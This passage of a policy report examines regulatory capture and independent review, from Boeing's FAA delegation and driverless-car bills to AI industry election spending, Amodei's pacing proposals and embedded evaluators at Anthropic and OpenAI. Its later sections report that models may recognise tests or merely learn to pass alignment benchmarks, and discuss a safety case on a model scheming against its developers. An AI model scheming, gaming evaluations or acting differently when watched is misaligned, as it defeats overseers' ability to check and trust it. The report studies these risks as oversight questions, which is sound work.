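The manufacturer still employs and pays these representatives. In February 2024, an expert panel created by the law reported that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but not eliminated them. Managers could still affect representatives' pay and their risk of being laid off.

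A month before the panel reported, a door plug, which covers an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX soon after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The NTSB found that workers at Boeing's factory had removed the plug for a repair, which nobody recorded, and refitted it without its four bolts. The board blamed Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and supervision of its factory workers, and listed ineffective FAA oversight as a contributing factor.

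The fault arose in production, so the accident is not good evidence that the law's design reforms had failed. But it showed that those reforms did little about factories. The law had also required the FAA to make manufacturers run safety management systems, which are formal processes for finding and controlling hazards. The agency did not issue the rule until 2024 and gave existing manufacturers until 2027 to comply.

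Less delegation might not have prevented the accident either. Since 2019 the FAA had itself issued the final airworthiness certificate for each new MAX, so its inspectors had cleared the Alaska aircraft. But a final inspection could not easily reveal missing bolts behind a cabin wall. The inspectors needed an accurate record of the work, which only Boeing could supply.

Boeing retains substantial authority in late 2026. In 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's general authorisation for three years, so the company's employees can still approve design work for the agency. That September, the FAA also let Boeing resume issuing final certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, alternating weeks with the agency. The FAA said this would give its inspectors more time to watch production in the factory.

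## Industry influence on rules for driverless cars and advanced AI

Boeing influenced how a regulator applied existing rules. Makers of driverless cars and advanced AI can influence the content of the rules for their products, because Congress and the regulators have yet to write most of them. By Carpenter's standard, a claim of capture still requires evidence of industry influence, a resulting policy change and harm to the public.

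### Two bills on driverless cars

The United States has no federal law specifically on the safety of driverless cars, and 34 states have their own rules. Two bills before Congress in 2026 would fill the gap in different ways, as Reason's *The Self-Driving Car Fight in Congress Isn't Really About Safety at All* explains.

| | SELF DRIVE Act | Stay in Your Lane Act |
|---|---|---|
| Main requirement | The manufacturer writes a safety case and certifies its own system | The manufacturer defines an operational design domain, and the system may not operate outside it |
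| Supporters | Waymo, Tesla, Aurora, Uber, the US Chamber of Commerce | Consumer Reports, Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety |
| Progress | Passed a House subcommittee by 12 votes to 11 in February 2026 | Introduced in the Senate |

Under the SELF DRIVE Act, a manufacturer would submit its safety case to NHTSA and could start operating unless the agency objected. Neither NHTSA nor an outside reviewer would have to examine the case first. The bill's standard uses terms such as "sufficient" and "appropriately", which leave the manufacturer wide discretion. Its sponsor, Bob Latta, argues that the country needs a single framework to protect the public and compete with China, according to Fox News' *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states*.

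Companion legislation would also raise the cap on exemptions for cars that don't meet federal equipment standards, for example because they have no steering wheel. A manufacturer can currently ask to deploy up to 2,500 such cars a year. The new limit would be 90,000.

The higher cap would multiply the effect of any error in the safety case. Suppose each car drives 50,000 miles a year. At the 2022 death rate, human drivers covering the same distance would cause these deaths:

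| Cars | Miles in a year | Deaths with human drivers | If the system is twice as dangerous | If it is twice as safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 125 million | 1.7 | 1.7 more | 0.8 fewer |
| 90,000 | 4.5 billion | 60 | 60 more | 30 fewer |

A larger fleet would also produce evidence sooner. By Kalra and Paddock's method, 5 billion miles gives an even chance of showing that a car is 20% safer than human drivers, and 90,000 cars would nearly cover that distance in a year. But if the system turned out to be dangerous, dozens of members of the public would have died before this was discovered.

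The industry unanimously supports the subcommittee's version of the bill, which differs from an earlier draft that Democrats helped write. A changed draft is the kind of evidence Carpenter's standard requires, but a critic would also need to know who asked for the changes. Reason claims in its headline that established companies wrote the bill for themselves, but its evidence is about who would benefit.

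Policy has not changed yet either. Mondaq's *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework For Commercial Motor Vehicles* (2026) reported in June that it was unclear whether the responsible House committee could agree on a bill. The committee had already passed other vehicle legislation that had no major provisions on automated driving. Both bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

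The Stay in Your Lane Act would also affect competitors unequally. Waymo's cars already keep to mapped areas, so the company would have to change little to comply. Tesla lets customers use its driver-assistance software on any road, and the bill's definition of automation covers that software. Reason looked for evidence that the bill's drafters had shaped it around Waymo's practice and found none. One weakness of the bill is that the manufacturer chooses the domain. Unless NHTSA can reject a domain that is too broad, a company could comply by declaring that its system works on nearly every road.

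### Warning devices for driverless lorries

One industry campaign has already changed policy. Federal rules require warning devices on the road around a broken-down lorry, and a driverless lorry has nobody to put them there. In 2023 Aurora, which develops driverless lorries, and Waymo asked to use flashing beacons on the cab instead. Reason's *House Transportation Bill Eliminates Obscure Rule That Effectively Bans Driverless Trucks* (2026) reports that the Biden administration refused, the companies went to court, and in October 2025 the Trump administration settled by giving Aurora a waiver. Aurora has to get it renewed every three months and collect data on how well the beacons work.

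The industry clearly had influence in this case, and policy clearly changed, but it is not clear that the change did harm. Aurora and Waymo submitted studies in which drivers reacted similarly to beacons and roadside devices. The companies had an obvious interest in that result, but the government had no strong evidence against it and announced its own study after refusing the request. Beacons would also spare human lorry drivers from walking into traffic. If the old rule protects nobody, removing it benefits the public as well as the industry.

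The BUILD America 250 Act, a $580 billion transport bill, would extend permission to use the beacons to the whole industry and forbid the regulator from withdrawing it. The ban on withdrawal is much harder to defend than the beacons, because Aurora is still collecting the evidence. If the beacons proved dangerous, the regulator would have to wait for Congress to change the law.

The same bill would require the Transportation Department to write a safety standard for driverless lorries within two years. Manufacturers would certify, in a safety case, that a lorry is at least as safe as one with a human driver. The safety case would have to cover specific skills, such as recognising school buses and emergency vehicles, according to FreightWaves' *BUILD America 250 Act hands AV trucks a fed framework*. This is firmer than the adjectives in the SELF DRIVE Act, but manufacturers would still judge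 their own products.

The bill passed by 62 votes to 2 in a House committee, not in the whole House, despite the title of Mondaq's article. *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in November campaigners were still petitioning Democrats to abandon the bill.

### The Zoox exemption and the standards consortium

On 30 July 2026 NHTSA gave Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, a two-year exemption from several equipment standards, which lets it commercially deploy up to 2,500 cars a year without steering wheels or pedals. Reason's *The Trump Administration Just Named a Front-Runner in the Robotaxi Race* calls this the first commercial exemption for a driverless car. NHTSA exempted Nuro's small delivery vehicle in 2020, but Zoox's exemption is the first for carrying passengers.

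Reason warns that NHTSA may build its standards around one favoured company, because the agency plans for its oversight to "evolve as Zoox's technology advances". The phrase could also mean that the agency intends to repeat its checks whenever Zoox changes its software.

NHTSA announced on the same day that it would work for three years with SAE Industry Technologies Consortia, a trade association, to speed up a national safety standard. The agency is helping fund a $5 million consortium of experts who will make recommendations. Public money makes the group less dependent on carmakers, but the companies still employ many of the people who understand the technology. A group that drafts recommendations can also set the agenda, which is the channel of influence that Wei and colleagues' interviewees named most often. Whether the consortium leads to capture will depend on who its members are,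 which evidence they see and whether NHTSA publishes their disagreements.

Zoox applied for an exemption and got it, which the law allows. That isn't enough to show improper influence. Cyclists' groups, road safety organisations and disability rights groups supported the exemption, while transport unions opposed it. Nobody has shown that the exemption has harmed the public.

There is also a good case for NHTSA's plan to drop equipment rules that serve only human drivers. A car without a steering column has one fewer hard object in front of its occupants in a crash, so an old rule could prevent a safer design.

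However, NHTSA has permitted the cars before finishing its planned tests of how well such software drives.

### Staff cuts and job moves at NHTSA

NHTSA has fewer people to do this work than at the start of 2025. That February it dismissed about 4% of its employees, including several from the small office that dealt with automated vehicles. Reuters reported a few months later that voluntary departures were cutting the agency's staff from 772 to 555, a fall of 28%. Hiring since then may have made up some of the loss.

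Elon Musk was leading the government's cost-cutting drive while NHTSA was investigating Tesla's driving software, which was a serious conflict of interest. But the cuts also affected many agencies that have nothing to do with cars, so they are weak evidence that Musk singled out NHTSA to protect Tesla.

Staff numbers would matter even more under the SELF DRIVE Act, because companies could operate until the agency objects. A shortage of reviewers delays companies when they need approval first, but under the bill it may leave unsafe cars unchallenged. Companies would therefore have a reason to prefer a small agency.

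Officials have moved between NHTSA and the industry for years. David Strickland, who ran the agency until 2014, became the spokesman for a coalition of driverless-car companies. His successor, Mark Rosekind, joined Zoox in 2017. Jonathan Morrison, the current head, was previously the agency's chief lawyer and then worked for Apple.

These moves create the incentives that the job-offer model describes, but they don't show that anyone made a lenient decision in return. Rosekind joined Zoox nine years before its exemption, under a different administration. Morrison has publicly told companies to stop their cars from obstructing emergency crews.

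NHTSA has also continued to investigate the companies. In October 2025 it opened an inquiry, covering about 2.9 million vehicles, into traffic violations by Tesla's driving software. It has since opened investigations into Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi, and Waymo's school-bus recall.

These actions are hard to reconcile with strong capture. The agency could still be weaker and miss faults it would once have found, because a list of open investigations doesn't include those the agency never started. By Carpenter's standard, policy has changed through the loss of staff and harm is plausible, but there is little evidence that the industry caused the change.

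### Election spending by the AI industry

AI companies' political spending has grown quickly. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024 and Anthropic reported $720,000, and both spent more in 2025. Far more money went into the November 2026 elections through super PACs, political committees that may spend unlimited amounts if they don't coordinate with candidates.

Two networks with opposing aims led the spending. According to Gold's *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (2025), Leading the Future wants a single federal framework in place of state rules, while Public First, founded by a Democratic and a Republican former member of Congress, supports candidates who want to regulate AI. Fundraising figures in the table come from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026), and spending and results come from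 NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main named donors | Greg Brockman of OpenAI; investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Anthropic, which gave half the money raised |
| Raised, as reported on 30 September | $125 million | $80 million |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
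| Backed candidates who won | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |
| Spent on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Published totals vary because they count different things. Together, the two networks had raised about $205 million but spent about $117 million. The $125 million figure is Leading the Future's own for the second half of 2025, but its main committee's official filing showed only $50.3 million, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). Some of the difference may have gone to affiliated committees or to its non-profit arm, which can run ads on political issues without naming its donors.

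Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife gave Leading the Future $25 million. He backed out of giving another $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected to the campaign against Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the state's AI safety law. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) puts the couple's total political giving at $50 million, mostly for Republican campaigns, and Andreessen and Horowitz's at $116 million. These totals include donations to Leading the Future as well as other political groups, so adding them to Leading the Future's total would count some money twice.

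Meta set up a separate group, partly to counter state regulation of AI. On the other side, Guardrails Alliance, which campaigns against candidates backed by the AI industry, spent more than $1 million opposing two candidates who lost, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*.

### What the money bought

Leading the Future's 85% success rate is weak evidence of influence, because the group supported many candidates in safe seats. Most of the candidates it backed in competitive races lost, according to WIRED reporting summarised in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. The group's network and a closely linked committee spent $4 million to $5 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina. She lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points two years earlier.

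Public First's lower success rate doesn't prove that it failed either, since a group that enters closer contests should expect to lose more often. Two of its winners, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, wrote major state AI laws and will bring that expertise to Congress. But voters might have supported them anyway, so it is unclear from their wins how much the money helped.

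Bores's primary defeat in June was Leading the Future's best-known success, although Public First spent almost twice as much supporting him. Primaries were still a sensible place to spend. Kalla and Broockman (2018) reviewed field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising had no persuasive effect on average in American general elections. Both can work better in primaries, where voters can't simply choose by party. The two AI networks spent $50.7 million on primaries and put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races, according to an Intercept analysis cited by HR NEWS.

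A donation doesn't guarantee a politician's support. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million helping Byron Donalds become governor of Florida, and he then endorsed state AI rules that its donors opposed.

The threat of spending could still influence legislators in ways that election results don't show. A legislator who saw $8 million go into defeating Bores might decide not to introduce an AI bill. Sacha Haworth, who runs a group critical of large technology companies, argues that this was the aim. But legislators also have to worry about voters. Two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll expected AI to do society more harm than good, and 43 cities voted to restrict data centres. Some of that opposition is about electricity bills and land, so it doesn't translate directly into support for safety tests.

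Opponents of regulation also have an easier task because most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, so 41 senators can stop one. As of early December 2026, Congress has passed no general AI safety law, which suits Leading the Future but was also true before the group existed.

In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. His allies had already tried to pass a bill that would block such laws for ten years. CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* described that bill in June 2025, two months before Leading the Future launched. The group's money therefore can't explain the original preference for blocking state laws, though the industry may have influenced it in other ways.

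The second change was to Bores's own law, New York's RAISE Act. After the legislature passed it, the governor negotiated amendments that cut the maximum fine from $30 million to $3 million and removed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Technology companies had lobbied against the original. The governor said the amendments were meant to align the law with California's, which is a legitimate aim because similar laws are easier to comply with.

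This is the best evidence in AI of policy moving towards what the industry wanted. It partly meets the second part of Carpenter's standard, because the text changed in that direction after lobbying, but nobody outside the negotiations can say how much the lobbying mattered. There is no evidence of harm yet, because the law does not take effect until January 2027.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that the companies promised to maintain internal controls, hire an external auditor and set up a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it morally binding.

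Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, welcomed the accord but regards it as insufficient. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports his argument that a single company abandoning its voluntary commitments would be enough to endanger the public. The number of signatories makes this more likely. If each of the six has a 95% chance of keeping its promises for a year, and their decisions are independent, the chance that all six do so is

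0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74

The chance that at least one company broke its promises would then be about one in four. In practice the decisions wouldn't be independent, since a company that saw a competitor gain by cutting corners would be tempted to do the same.

Companies helped write the standards they will follow under the accord. It would amount to capture if it replaced a binding law that would have protected the public better. No such law was close to passing in September, and Trump had already rejected stricter regulation. The accord may make regulation easier if it gets companies used to outside audits. But it could also give legislators a reason to do nothing, and a critic would need evidence from their discussions to show that this had happened.

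### Amodei's proposals for legislation

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, sets out five principles for a law on the most advanced models. Amodei rejects a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also presents several of Anthropic's voluntary measures as first steps towards this framework.

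Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) and InfoCom summarise the details.

| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic does now |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment before training or internal use, as well as before release | Has begun to assess internal training and use |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by a government agency or a body it licenses, with power to block a model | Tests models before release |
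| Embedded evaluators | Outside reviewers with access like an employee's | Has begun working with such reviewers |
| Speed limit | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model helps to build its successors | Waits 14 days |
| Pacing | No training or use beyond set levels of capability unless safeguards improve too | Has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks |

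The speed limit addresses recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better AI models, which then do the same. People need time to study each model before it influences the next. METR, the AI safety organisation that investigated the Hugging Face attack, reviewed internal data from Anthropic and estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. The researchers attributed much of the increase to help from AI, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

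Critics on the safety side think the proposal is too weak. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI argues that progress could still accelerate dramatically under it. A fixed wait limits how often a new model can join the research, but not how much each model improves on the last. The fifth principle is meant to cover this, but its effect would depend on thresholds that Amodei has not set.

Tests that can block a model also require someone to know what a dangerous result looks like. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that neither scientists nor regulators can yet reliably identify one. Companies might then continue dangerous work with official approval, which Westover and Sheffield call a form of regulatory capture. Their objection is a good reason to set cautious thresholds and to let the regulator refuse approval when the evidence is unclear.

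In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi supports most of the proposal but doubts that required risk reports can constrain a company that wants to evade them. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California law and keeps a separate one of its own. Having two documents doesn't prove bad faith, since a legal filing and an internal policy can serve different purposes, but a regulator would need to check the company's decisions against both.

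Amodei also wants federal law to set minimum requirements that states could exceed in most areas. Companies that followed the new rules would still be liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care. This matters in judging his motives, because a company seeking regulation to protect itself would normally want exemption from state laws and lawsuits in return.

### Two opposite charges against Anthropic

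Some critics accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules to hold back its competitors. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, argues that rules made for companies that can afford large legal teams let those companies write the rules and shut others out. He also objects that Anthropic's Dario Amodei discusses how to control AI but neglects how to control officials who could switch it off.

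His first objection doesn't fit the proposals well. In June, Anthropic proposed rules that would cover only developers that train very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes the thresholds. A start-up with $50 million in revenue and a modest research budget would be exempt, but it could face a barrier later if it grew past a threshold and had to pay for audits and tests all at once. The exemption also creates a safety risk, since a small company might build a dangerous model.

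The proposed waiting period could even hurt Anthropic more than its competitors, depending on which models it covered. Amodei says that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a 90-day delay only for models that advance the frontier could erase most of the leader's advantage. A rule that covered every powerful model would delay all the leading companies and preserve their order.

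Amodei's foreign policy proposals place the clearest burden on rivals. He wants to block shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China and cut off Chinese companies' remote access to data centres, which would directly weaken Anthropic's Chinese competitors. He argues that a larger American lead would give companies room to develop AI more carefully. That could be true, but Anthropic would also benefit if companies used the lead to make money instead.

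Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) claims that the outside reviewers enforcing the rules would come from institutions controlled by Anthropic, its investors and Amodei's personal associates. Shared funding and personal ties are good reasons to examine a reviewer's independence, but they don't amount to control. Amodei's plan also allows government agencies to do the testing themselves. The risk of capture is greater if the government lacks staff and licenses outside bodies that depend on AI companies for money or access.

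Other critics accuse Anthropic of pushing for weak rules while its chief executive calls for strong ones. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, praised the essay but said that Anthropic had used its influence to support only one federal bill. The bill, an industry draft from October, would have overridden some state AI laws and let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of catastrophic harm. A month later, Amodei asked for broader powers to block models and more freedom for the states.

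Common Dreams describes the October draft as the only bill that Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted, but Bullock's own claim covered only federal bills. The Decoder reports that Anthropic had publicly supported state AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. Anthropic had also provided about half of Public First's $80 million. Those actions count against Bullock's statement that everything about Anthropic's lobbying suggests a company seeking as little oversight as possible. But the company's support for the October draft is hard to reconcile with the November essay.

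Both charges can be partly right, because a company can want demanding rules for its competitors and flexible ones for itself. Anthropic also gains commercially if customers and investors see it as the careful company. It completed a record stock market listing 11 days before the essay appeared. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) had questioned in September whether the AI industry should police itself at all, pointing out that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow down.

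None of the five principles is law, so neither charge yet meets Carpenter's standard. Anthropic has plainly tried to influence policy, and so have OpenAI's president and other investors on the opposite side. Their disagreement gives legislators two sources of information instead of one, although both sides want AI companies to keep building more powerful models.

Bullock proposed a useful test of Anthropic's sincerity, which is to write the strong bill that Amodei's essay describes and ask whether the company supports it. Public support alone would be weak evidence if the bill had no chance of passing. The amendments that Anthropic's lobbyists asked for in private would be better evidence, especially any that changed the thresholds, the length of the waiting period or the government's power to block a model.

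## What makes an independent review independent

A company can call for strict laws in public and still control the evidence that regulators see. Independent review is the usual answer to this problem. It means assessment by people whose selection, pay, access and conclusions the developer does not control. Few reviews meet that definition in full, so it helps to ask six questions about each one:

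1. Who selects the reviewer? A developer can choose someone it expects to be lenient.
2. Who pays? A reviewer who hopes for repeat business has a reason to please the client.
3. Who sets the scope? A review of one model can't reveal a fault in how the company isolates its tests.
4. Who controls access? Reviewers can't assess records they never see.
5. Who controls publication? A company may hold back a finding, or the evidence behind it.
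6. Can the reviewer stop deployment? If not, the company can thank the reviewer and release the product anyway.

| Arrangement | Selects the reviewer | Pays | Sets the scope | Controls access | Controls publication | Can the reviewer stop deployment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution audits in Gujarat, old system | Factory | Factory | Regulator | Factory | Auditor reports to the regulator | No, but the regulator can act |
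| Pollution audits in Gujarat, reformed | Random draw | Central fund | Regulator | Factory | Auditor reports to the regulator | No, but the regulator can act |
| Outside review of a DeepMind safety case | Reviewers | No known payment from DeepMind | Reviewers | DeepMind | Reviewers | No |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors | METR chooses methods and criteria | Anthropic | METR, subject to redactions | No |
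| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Not yet public | Anthropic | Anthropic can require approval | No |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI | Transluce, except computing costs | Both, by agreement | OpenAI | Transluce, subject to redactions | No |
| Boeing's delegated staff | Boeing, with FAA approval since 2020 | Boeing | FAA | Boeing | Not public | Yes, by withholding approval |
| Pentagon test office | President and Senate | Congress | Office approves test plans | Office has a legal right to records | Office reports to Congress | No, but full production must wait for its report |

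Boeing's staff could withhold an approval but worked for the company that wanted it, while the DeepMind reviewers had no obligations to DeepMind, which was free to ignore them.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires many polluting factories to have an outside auditor measure their emissions. Traditionally, each factory chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator. The experiment covered 473 factories and placed about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules.

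Under those rules, auditors were assigned to factories at random. A central fund paid them a fixed fee, high enough to cover real testing. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' readings, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, but engineers found that 59% actually did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. The factories they audited cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between factories, and the worst polluters made most of the cuts.

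Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the problem was mainly their incentives rather than their character or skill. But the experiment changed selection, payment and checking together, so it can't show how much each contributed. The factories also had reason to fear an honest report because the regulator could penalise them, and if it had lacked that power, honest reports might have changed nothing.

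### Why a safety case is harder to check

In Gujarat, a second engineer could put a probe into the same chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit. Emissions vary from day to day, so one mismatch between the two engineers' readings proves little, but hundreds of readings just under the limit are hard to explain innocently.

A safety case for an advanced AI model makes a claim about rare future harm, which nobody can measure directly. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but training may only have taught the model to do well on those tests. Some models also recognise when they are being tested. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that test results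 may provide little information about behaviour outside the test setting (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). He still thinks there is fairly strong evidence that current models don't cheat on tasks in pursuit of long-term goals.

This difficulty weakens the threat of a re-check. Suppose an auditor gains b from a falsely favourable report. Someone re-checks the report with probability q, the re-check exposes the falsehood with probability d, and exposure costs the auditor L. Honesty pays if

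q × d × L > b

Suppose an auditor gains $5,000 from a false report, and one report in five is re-checked. If a re-check exposes 90% of false readings, a penalty of about $28,000 is enough to keep the auditor honest. If it exposes only 10% of unsound safety cases, the penalty has to exceed $250,000. A regulator can improve detection by identifying the parts of a safety case that a second team can repeat. For the shop's refund agent, that team could try to get past the £200 payment limit. It would find it harder to check a claim that the agent is honest with customers.

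### The review of DeepMind's safety case

Reviewers can also find flaws in an argument without repeating any tests. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Stephen Barrett and colleagues, 2026) examines a safety case that Google DeepMind published for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend.

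The argument's first premise is that a scheming model would need both the stealth of a top human expert and situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances, to cause severe harm. The second is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these, according to DeepMind's tests. The conclusion follows if both premises are true, so the reviewers concentrated on what the premises covered and what supported them.

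Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four months of one person's full-time work. DeepMind had little contact with them beyond clarifying its main claim before they started and having the chance to comment on a draft near the end.

The reviewers found that the scope was unclear in several ways:

- DeepMind did not define "severe harm" in the safety case. The reviewers had to choose their own threshold, which included losses above $1 billion or at least 100 deaths from one incident.
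- It was unclear whether the claim covered only the model or also the tools, memory and other software attached to it.
- The case covered "internal deployment", which could mean use by DeepMind's researchers or by the whole of Google, with about 185,000 employees.
- The case did not say what would make it expire, although developers want to improve some of the very abilities that would undermine it.

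They also challenged the first premise with two historical cases. In 2012, a faulty software release at Knight Capital, a trading firm, sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In 2024, a faulty security update from CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. In both cases, one change to a powerful system got past ordinary controls without stealth.

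These cases weaken the premise but don't refute it. Both were accidents, and a deliberately harmful change might look more suspicious to a colleague checking it. Knight Capital's loss was also less than half the reviewers' $1 billion threshold. Their criticism of DeepMind's evidence is harder to answer. DeepMind claimed that humans under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm and cited "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of assertion, with no worked examples or formal analysis.

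Barrett and colleagues had no access to DeepMind's hazard analysis, its model of the whole system or its reasons for considering its checks rigorous enough. They could not tell whether such documents existed, or whether DeepMind had used the safety case when deciding to release the model. They praised the company for publishing a clear argument and its tests, without which they could have done very little.

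In only four person-months, the review found gaps in the argument that affect the conclusions the safety case can support. It did not show that the model is dangerous, and judging whether the gaps matter in practice would require the internal documents.

### Promises of access at Anthropic and OpenAI

On 12 September 2026, Amodei promised that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with access close to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same. Amodei said these evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control".

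Six days later, more than 100 researchers and evaluators published an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted reviewers to have the same access as highly privileged employees, private conversations with staff, control over their own reports and protection from retaliation. They also wanted reviewers to have no other significant business with the company they review.

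Anthropic's first choice of reviewer, the consulting firm Accenture, did not meet this last condition. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Accenture and Anthropic had formed a joint business group in December 2025, and Anthropic is paying for the review, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Because the partnership promotes Anthropic's tools to other businesses, a damaging report on Anthropic could hurt Accenture's sales. NPR found that the companies' press releases did not mention the conflict. Nobody has shown that the conflict has affected Accenture's work, which is at an early stage.

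In October Reuters reported that both AI companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Its anonymous sources said the companies still wanted strict editorial control on 5 October because they feared evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. Other proposals would have had company staff observe the evaluators at work or barred evaluators from working at two AI companies at once.

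Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it already knew would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it kept the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said that it wanted only the right to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions.

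On 15 October, a few days after that report, Anthropic announced firmer terms for METR. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have desks, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

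Anthropic gives other evaluators less freedom. Those on the lowest of its three tiers carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, started on that tier.

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares the evaluators to bank examiners, whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic admits that the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners work for an agency with legal powers, while Anthropic invited METR and could end the arrangement.

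### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI announced its own arrangements on 16 November. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, gives the terms for all four organisations.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers | OpenAI approves which employees it can talk to |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Its reports are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
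| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with no published results on internal-only models |

Critics said that this was far less than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that no evaluator could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI answered that there are no standards yet for such reviews, that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

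Transluce, one of OpenAI's evaluators, agrees with the critics about access. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it and must approve each member of Transluce's staff. Even so, the terms contain useful protections. Transluce takes no payment, will publish which requests OpenAI refused, and will give its full findings to an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

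More worryingly, Apollo's terms bar it from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. If an engineer mentions an abandoned test and OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal but not the test. This protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also makes employees less useful as a source about discarded evidence.

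thezvi notes another omission. None of the four reviews will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Such a check could have caught a lapse like the poor isolation behind the Hugging Face attack, which was a failure of the company's procedures as well as of its models.

As of early December 2026, Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes much closer to what the companies promised than OpenAI's pilots do. Transluce is due to start work this month and Apollo's four months will run into 2027, so it is too early to judge whether embedded evaluators find dangers that the companies missed.

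### METR's earlier reviews of Anthropic

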